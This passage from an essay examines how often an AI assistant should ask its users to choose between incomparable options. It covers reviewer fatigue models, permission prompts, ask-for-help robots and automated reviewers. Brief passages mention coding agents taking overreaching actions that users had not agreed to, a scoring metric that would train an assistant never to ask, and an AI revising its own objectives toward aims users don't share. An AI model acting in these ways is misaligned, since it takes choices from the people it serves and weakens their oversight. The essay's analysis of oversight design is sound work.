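This suggests an outcome for the deferral rule that the objection's five premises leave out. Suppose that after a month of 38 questions a day, someone in the household tells the assistant to stop asking and just decide. That person is delegating the choices rather than rubber-stamping them. If the household wants to give up all 38 choices, the rule's supporters have little reason to complain. But if it is only tired of the 33 that don't matter to it, it also loses the five that do.

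People who haven't yet been asked many questions seem to want them. In Yan's study, one group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. For each kind, they could allow it, forbid it or have the assistant ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 people chose it for all four. A household that could set standing policies might do the same, and those policies would prevent far fewer questions than ones that allowed or forbade the action.

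People who had chosen to be asked were not stricter when the assistant asked them. In the group that set rules, people approved 67 per cent of the actions beyond the assistant's tasks that it asked them about, compared with 40 per cent in the group that had to decide on everything. Part of the gap arises because people who would have refused had already chosen "never", leaving more easy-going people to answer. But even counting automatic refusals and approvals, 60 per cent of the unrequested actions went ahead in the group that set rules. The comparison isn't fully random, because Yan had assigned some late recruits directly to that group. Still, people who have chosen to decide case by case may feel in control and look less hard at each case.

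### Permissions and plans

None of these studies asked people to choose between options they couldn't rank, so we have to decide which of the agents' questions a deferral question is most like before we can apply the evidence to the deferral rule.

When an agent asks permission to act, the person has to judge whether the action is safe. A fact usually settles this, such as whether a command will delete a database, and an automated check can often establish it better than a tired person. When an agent asks for approval of a plan, the answer depends partly on what the person wants. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. When Anthropic examined the real overreaching actions that its check had missed, it found that the check had mostly recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. But a deferral question is clearly closer to a request to approve a plan, because if Lisbon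 and Barcelona are incomparable, no check could find out which is better.

If deferral questions are like plans, the 39 per cent rejection rate for plans is encouraging, because it means that at most 61 per cent of answers to plans can be approvals given out of habit. The same people, using the same product, approve nearly all permission prompts, which suggests that the habit depends on the type of question rather than the person.

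Other evidence also suggests that people care more about direction than about individual steps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and used a model to list the decisions in each. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and which approach to take, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54 per cent because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34 per cent because of a risky command. More than half wanted the agent to pause when their instructions were ambiguous.

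People may also use permission prompts to steer the agent. Users reject 3 per cent of prompts. If all of those were dangerous, and users noticed only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, as the testers did, then about 22 per cent of all prompts would have to be dangerous. OpenAI's automated reviewer refused about 1 per cent. The comparison is rough, since it combines two companies' products and a laboratory study, but it suggests that people rejected most of these commands for reasons other than danger.

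There are also reasons not to rely on the 39 per cent figure. Anthropic doesn't say how many plans it covers or what counts as rejecting one. Someone who liked a plan but wanted one step changed may count as having rejected it. People can also turn on a mode in which Claude Code plans before it acts, and those who do have already decided that they want a say.

More importantly, people may reject a plan because it is wrong. Suppose users reject 39 plans out of 100, and in 30 of those the agent had misunderstood the task. Only the other nine rejections would resemble a choice between Lisbon and Barcelona. The reasons developers gave Wu and colleagues for stepping in were mostly mistakes of this kind. A couple who reject a plan because it puts them in a hotel with stairs, when one of them uses a wheelchair, have paid attention, but they haven't chosen between incomparable options. When neither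 option contains a mistake, people may look less closely because nothing stands out.

Plans are also much rarer than permission prompts. In a typical Claude Code session, the user gives about four instructions, and each sets off around ten actions. Even if the agent wrote a plan for every instruction, which it doesn't, there would be about one plan for every ten actions. People may read plans carefully because plans are about direction, because they are rare, or because a lot of work depends on them. Only the first reason applies to every deferral question. At 38 a day, deferral questions would be about as frequent as permission prompts, and most would be about minor matters.

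Approving a plan also differs from choosing between two plans. A person can accept a plan with one click, but rejecting it leaves the agent to work out why. Salerno and colleagues call for tools that let people show whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. If the assistant proposes Barcelona and the couple say no, they may want Lisbon, a cheaper hotel in Barcelona, or to stay at home. If it asks a neutral question instead, it learns which option they want, though they could still answer without thinking.

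Some of the questions coding agents ask are more like deferral questions than their plans are. Anthropic's study of autonomy sorted a sample of 500,000 turns by why Claude Code had stopped. The most common reason, at 35 per cent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, while asking for approval accounted for 11 per cent. Some of those choices must have been between approaches that were good in different ways, such as a quick fix and a slower one that would be easier to maintain. These figures don't show how people answered. Swapping the order of the options, as in the earlier test for rubber-stamping, would show how people treat such questions much more directly than the 39 per cent does.

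## How many questions to ask, and which

If an AI asks too many questions, people may ignore them or switch them off, but if it asks too few, it takes over choices that people wanted to make. The right number depends on how quickly people's attention to the questions fades. Nobody has measured that rate for questions about incomparable options, but several researchers have assumed one and worked out what an AI should do given it.

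### A reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, imagines a person who reviews the actions an AI agent wants to take. The reviewer is certain to judge the first *C* requests properly. After that, each request lowers the chance of a proper judgement by 2 percentage points, until the chance reaches 20 per cent and stays there. If *C* is 10, the chance is 60 per cent for the 30th request and 20 per cent for the 50th and every later one.

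Turan applied this formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, 83 of them risky enough to need a person's approval or a refusal. An AI scored the risk of each action, and the simulated reviewer saw only those above a threshold. With *C* at 10, 69 per cent of the risky actions got through if the reviewer saw every action, and 56 per cent if the reviewer saw only the highest-scoring 64 per cent. With *C* at 50, 39 per cent got through if the reviewer saw every action, and 22 per cent if the reviewer saw only the highest-scoring 72 per cent.

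Turan says that the formula is an assumption and that these results follow from it. The formula is probably also too generous, since real people make mistakes even when fresh. The idea of a reviewer who tires comes from Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their system, FALCON, decides whether an AI or a human expert should classify each image, based partly on how many the expert has already done. The simulated experts warm up, peak, tire and recover fully overnight. On four sets of images, FALCON was more accurate than systems that treat people as equally reliable all day. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, took a simpler approach and limited how many cases each of nine simulated fraud analysts could take. Their system reduced the cost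 of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4 per cent.

Turan's formula gives an estimate for the household whose assistant makes 300 choices a day. Suppose *C* is 10, the household starts fresh each morning, and five of the day's questions matter to it, spread evenly among the rest. If the assistant asks 150 questions, the household thinks properly about the first 10, about 23.6 of the next 40 on average, and about 20 of the last 100. That is about 36 per cent of the questions, so on average it thinks properly about 1.8 of the five that matter. The next table gives the results for the three triggers and for the other two capacities Turan tried.

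| Questions that matter and get real thought, out of 5 | 150 asked | 38 asked | 13 asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C* = 10 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| *C* = 25 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| *C* = 50 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The table assumes that the narrower triggers keep all five questions that matter. The close-split trigger alone wouldn't, since only about 1.7 of its 13 questions would matter. The household would think properly about all of those, but if it were asked 38 questions, it would think properly about 3.9 that matter. Asking many questions can therefore work better than asking a few badly chosen ones, even though it tires the household.

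The total number of questions the household judges properly never falls as the assistant asks more, because a late question can't undo an earlier answer. With *C* at 10, the household properly judges about 13 out of 13 questions, 30 out of 38, and 54 out of 150. Turan's formula therefore supports the objection that asking is self-defeating only if wasted questions use up attention that other questions needed. If the five important questions came first each morning, they would all get full attention, even on a day with 150 questions. However, the formula leaves out the possibility that someone who expects 150 questions might give up before reading any.

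Small cuts help an overloaded person very little. Cutting 150 questions to 140, without losing any of the five, raises the number that get real thought from 1.79 to 1.84, while cutting 38 to 28 raises it from 3.9 to 4.4. A company that trims a few questions from a very long list and sees no improvement shouldn't conclude that the number of questions doesn't matter.

A daily limit like the fraud analysts' would work only if the assistant could tell which questions matter. If it asked 10 of its 38 questions, chosen at random, only about 1.3 of the important ones would reach the household. Dividing all 38 evenly between two people would do much better, raising the number that get real thought from 3.9 to 4.8. But that works only for choices one of them can make alone, unlike a couple's holiday.

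### Robots that ask when several options remain

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask a person for help. It works with a language model that plans the robot's next step. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. The language model proposes up to four next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then scores each option by how likely it is to be what the person wants, and KnowNo discards those that score below a threshold. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks the person to choose.

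The threshold comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. The researchers collected 400 example situations, labelled the correct step in each, and set the threshold low enough for the correct step to pass in a chosen share of them, such as 85 per cent. If new situations resemble the examples and people answer the robot's questions correctly, the robot will plan the right step at least about that often. A user who wants fewer mistakes can raise that share, and the robot will ask more questions.

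KnowNo already asks for help often. In one test, a robot arm using it sorted toy food for a simulated person, having been told only some of that person's tastes. It asked at 58 per cent of steps, and at least once in 92 per cent of trials. It succeeded in 74 per cent of trials, compared with 38 per cent when it never asked. In an office kitchen, another robot asked for help on 67 per cent of its tasks. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot in an ordinary kitchen would presumably ask less. With a weaker language model, KnowNo asked on 86 per cent of the kitchen tasks, so its rate partly reflects the planner's limited knowledge.

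*AmbiK* (2025) reports a repeat of the kitchen test with a similar language model, in which the planner asked 85 per cent of the time and succeeded 79 per cent of the time, compared with a success rate of 87 per cent in the original. *AmbiK* also introduces a new set of kitchen tasks and measures how well the options that KnowNo kept covered what the person intended. On tasks that depended on the person's preferences, coverage ranged from 2 to 32 per cent, depending on the language models used. An assistant can therefore ask constantly and still leave out the option the person wanted. For example, if it offers only Lisbon and Barcelona to a couple who would rather go to Porto, they may end up in the wrong city even if they answer carefully.

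Later systems are designed to ask less. Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP*, have the planner also score whether each option is possible and safe. This rules out the metal bowl, so the robot can put the plastic one in the microwave without asking. In real-world tests, this reduced requests for help by over 33 per cent at a success rate of 70 per cent. A household's assistant could rule out fully booked hotels in the same way without taking away any real choice. But these checks can't remove a question about two cities that are both possible and safe. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes further variants, including one that separates ambiguous instructions from tasks that are merely difficult. An assistant could use that distinction too, since it should do more research on a difficult task and ask the person about an ambiguous one.

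All these systems assume that there is a right answer, which is what the person wanted. If the couple have no preference between the two cities, nobody can label one as correct, so there is no label to use in setting the threshold. Ren and colleagues have a version that allows several acceptable answers. If someone asks for a soda and either Coke or Sprite would do, the robot succeeds by bringing either. This treats incomparable options as if they were equal, which is reasonable for drinks but would let a robot make Sartre's student's choice for him.

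The measures that researchers use to discourage needless questions would remove deferral questions too. *PACT* (2026) scores a robot by its accuracy divided by one plus the number of questions it asks per step. Suppose the household's assistant makes 300 choices, asks its 38 questions and gets everything right. It scores 1 ÷ (1 + 38/300), or 0.89. If it instead tosses a coin in those 38 cases and the evaluator marks half of them wrong, it gets 281 choices right and scores 0.94. Training an assistant to maximise this score would teach it never to ask. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a robot that estimates how well it would do alone and with help, and asks only when help is likely to be useful. If neither city is better, the couple's answer can't improve the result by this measure, so such a robot would have no reason to ask.

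AI agents in everyday use stop less often than these robots. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. According to Cosmic, a software company that summarised the study, it asked in 16.4 per cent of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted in 7.1 per cent. A turn typically has around ten actions, so this is about one question for every 60 actions, and an assistant that makes 300 choices a day would ask about five. The rate per action is probably lower, because complex tasks tend to have longer turns.

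Other deployed agents check in more often. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a study of 86 deployed systems, of which 68 per cent run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. An assistant that paused every ten steps would stop 30 times in 300 choices, even if none was hard. They also cite a comparison of two agents that were almost equally accurate when working alone. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. So an assistant's accuracy is a poor guide to how often it needs to ask.

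### Asking only when enough is at stake

Under a stakes threshold, the assistant asks only about choices that are important enough and picks at random among other incomparable options. Chang's account allows this, because her ban on coin flips between options on a par doesn't cover flips made for outside reasons such as saving time. Wang thinks picking arbitrarily is entirely appropriate between Lisbon and Barcelona but often seems unfitting in a case like that of Sartre's student.

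The threshold for asking must be set to save the principal's time. A travel company that sets it to keep customers from leaving its website is serving its own purposes, so the household should set the threshold, or at least be able to see and change it.

A perfect threshold would cut the household's questions from 38 a day to the five that matter, and all five would get real thought. The household would still decide everything it cared about, and it would have knowingly delegated the rest. An imperfect threshold has to be fairly accurate to improve on asking all 38. With *C* at 10, the household gives real thought to 3.9 of the five important questions when the assistant asks all 38, so a threshold that filters out more than one of the five does worse. With *C* at 25, the figure is 4.8, so filtering out even one does worse. People who tire slowly therefore have less to gain from a threshold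 and more to lose from a bad one, although any threshold would still save them time.

An engineer might have the assistant ask only about actions it can't undo, because that is easy to measure. Anthropic used Claude to classify almost a million actions by AI agents and found that 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. At that rate, two or three of the household's 300 choices a day would be irreversible. If the disagreement trigger fired for the usual 12.6 per cent of those, the assistant would ask about two questions a week. But these would often be the wrong questions. Anthropic counts sending an email to a customer as irreversible, while a couple can usually cancel a refundable holiday that they care about much more.

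Price has the same weakness, since a 20-euro birthday present for an estranged sister may matter more to someone than a 900-euro boiler. The assistant could let the household name the kinds of choice it wants to make, such as holidays and presents. People tend to choose "ask" for most things when they set rules in advance, as Yan's participants did, so the assistant should show how many questions each setting would have produced in the past month.

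Engineers can also set the threshold too low because they count the burden of each question separately. Turan gave a missed dangerous action 50 times the penalty of a needless question. Before fatigue was included, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to ask about almost everything. That calculation includes the annoyance of each needless question but not the way it reduces people's attention to later ones.

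Choices below the threshold can still add up. If the assistant makes 33 of them a day and the nicer option always costs 2 euros more, always taking the nicer one would cost about 24,000 euros a year more than always taking the cheaper one. Flipping a fair coin would add only about 12,000, and nobody could use it to steer the household towards expensive hotels. The assistant could also keep a running total and ask one question when it passes an amount the household has chosen. Wang points out that random picking partly releases the agent from accountability for what it does. This hardly matters when the choice is between bananas, but it is a reason to keep the threshold low when an AI chooses between job applicants.

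### Plans and policies instead of steps

The household's assistant could also ask about whole plans or standing policies. In the calculation for 300 choices in 30 plans, this could reduce 38 questions a day to between 4 and 22, though reaching 4 requires letting the assistant choose which plans the household sees. With a fixed weighting of price against quality, the assistant would have no questions to ask. A question about a policy should make clear what people are choosing.

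Wang's example of organ allocation, in which policymakers choose one rule for ranking every patient, shows how this can work. Offering a liver over a wider area helps the sickest patients wherever they live, but longer journeys cost more and put the organ at greater risk. Researchers simulated several rules, including one that subtracts a fixed penalty for distance from each patient's medical urgency. For each rule, they recorded total deaths, the differences between regions, how far the organs travelled and how ill the recipients were, so the policymakers could see what they were choosing.

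A household could compare policies in the same way. Its assistant could replay last year's choices with weights on price of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If the tipping points of the 38 daily questions are spread evenly over that range, and the nicer option always costs 2 euros more, a weight of 0.4 would cost the household about 28,000 euros a year more than a weight of 0.6. A weight of 0.5 would cost about 14,000 euros more than a weight of 0.6. It would be hard for the household to learn this from 38 separate questions.

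Policies suit the allocation of livers better than most household choices. Livers arrive one after another, the cases are alike, and patients have a claim to equal treatment. A committee that debated each liver would be slow and might treat similar patients differently. But nobody is wronged if a couple choose comfort in May and economy in June. Holding themselves to a single weighting would assume a correct exchange rate between price and comfort, and the options are incomparable because no such rate exists. A policy of giving country and family equal weight could even settle the case of Sartre's student, but he would have decided how to weigh two words without deciding whether to leave his mother.

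Sometimes nobody consciously makes the policy choice. In Wang's example of the self-driving car, engineers adjust the weights on safety, comfort and progress until the car drives well in tests. Nobody asks the passengers, and nobody claims that the result is a defensible judgement about who should bear which risks. So when a company says that its AI defers to people at the level of policy, it should be able to say who chose the policy and which alternatives they saw.

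### Saving questions for one sitting

Grouping questions reduces the number of interruptions but not the number of questions the household gets. Fewer interruptions would cut the burden of 38 long questions by about two-thirds.

But grouping could make tiredness worse. Turan's formula counts questions and ignores the time between them, so it gives 3.9 out of five whether the household answers 38 at once or through the day. If people recover during breaks, three sittings of about 13 questions would be much better than one, and with full recovery, nearly all five important questions would get real thought. FALCON's simulated experts recover only overnight, a simplification Zhang and colleagues chose to study fatigue by itself. An assistant could find out whether breaks help by trying both schedules and using planted bad options to check which one leaves people more alert.

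When the questions appear together on one page, the household still makes every decision, and seeing the choices side by side may improve some of them. Someone who sees six upgrades at 15 euros each will notice that they add up to 90 euros. But people may tick through a page of 38 questions without considering each one, and an "accept all" button would reduce all the decisions to a single approval.

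If the assistant waits until evening to ask, a hotel may also sell out or change its price, and an assistant that needs an answer before it can continue will do nothing in the meantime. Some questions depend on others. If the assistant saves up questions about three hotels in Lisbon and three in Barcelona, the couple will answer some about a city they won't visit. It should ask about the city first and the hotel afterwards, even though that means two sittings.

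### Reusing past answers

If each well-chosen answer halves the number of later questions, four answers would bring the household's 38 a day down to about 2. But when neither option was better, an arbitrary answer can mislead the assistant just as a careless approval can. If the household picks the comfortable hotel on a whim four times, the assistant will then choose comfort in nearly every close case. In the example with a 2-euro difference, the household would spend up to 28,000 euros a year more than if it had picked the plain hotel each time. If the assistant had tossed a coin in every case, the cheap and expensive picks would have roughly balanced out. By learning from arbitrary answers, the assistant instead adopts a policy that the household never decided on.

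The assistant can reduce this risk by asking whether the choice was a toss-up. If it was, the assistant should infer nothing about price, but should remember which hotel the household chose so that it doesn't ask about the same pair again. If the household had a reason, the assistant can store it. A reason such as "We've both read about Gaudí since we were students" would settle later choices between museums in Barcelona, but not how much to spend on a hotel. The assistant should also let its inferences expire, perhaps by asking one fresh question after every 50 choices that depended on an old answer.

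Answers reliably show whether someone wants to be asked. If the household replies "either is fine" to ten questions about groceries, the assistant learns to stop asking about groceries, even though it has learned nothing about price and quality. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot that learns from a person's answers how willing they are to help. After a person refused two requests in a row, the robot's estimate of the chance that they would help fell to 5 per cent. The robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors. The person agreed to the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80 per cent.

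An estimate that falls so quickly would be risky for the deferral rule. Someone who dismisses two questions about bananas during a meeting may still want a say about the holiday, so the assistant should keep a separate estimate for each kind of choice. The scissors suggest another remedy, which is to show the household why a question has come up, for example that the choice depends on how much it values a quiet room, so that it can judge whether to answer. FALCON's lower limit on the number of items sent to people could also help. If the household set a minimum of one or two questions a week, the assistant couldn't stop asking altogether just because people had once been busy.

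### A second AI as reviewer

A second AI could review the assistant's questions and remove many of them before anyone saw them, as automated checks already do with coding agents' permission requests. For the household, it could notice that one hotel costs more than its neighbour and is worse in every way, or find an old message in which one of the couple said they hate crowds. In both cases the assistant was wrong to treat the options as incomparable, so removing the question would not take a choice from the household.

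The reviewer can do this because those questions have answers. Wang, Wen and colleagues argue that an AI judge adds most value when it reads evidence that the first AI did not use. A message about crowds is evidence of that kind. If Lisbon and Barcelona are incomparable, more evidence won't make one of them better, so a reviewer that still picks Barcelona has applied its own weighting. If that weighting is permissible, it is one more in a set of weightings that already ranked the two cities differently. Having several reviewers vote amounts to the close-split trigger, which ignores how much the person cares.

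Even judgements of risk depend partly on values. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules, and label the 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe, and the cautious one only 45. Overall agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as what a command does, but much of it is about how much risk to accept to get work done. A company that lets an automated reviewer approve an agent's actions has therefore chosen a level of caution for its users, and should tell them what that level is.

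An automated reviewer can also hide the fact that there was a choice. If the assistant sends the question to a second AI, which replies "Barcelona approved", the household may think the answer has been checked and found correct, and will not know that it could just as reasonably have gone to Lisbon. The household would be better informed if the assistant tossed a coin and said so.

People resolve hard choices by deliberating until they come to prefer one option, and they may change what they care about on the way. Wang considers whether an AI could do the same instead of applying a weighting or tossing a coin. It would have to revise its own objectives. Wang knows of no technology that lets an AI do this as people do, and doubts that it would be worth the risk, because an AI that can change its objectives may come to pursue aims its users don't share. Its decisions would also become harder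 to explain. Even if an AI could deliberate this way and came to prefer that the student join the Free French, the student would still have to work out what he himself cares about.
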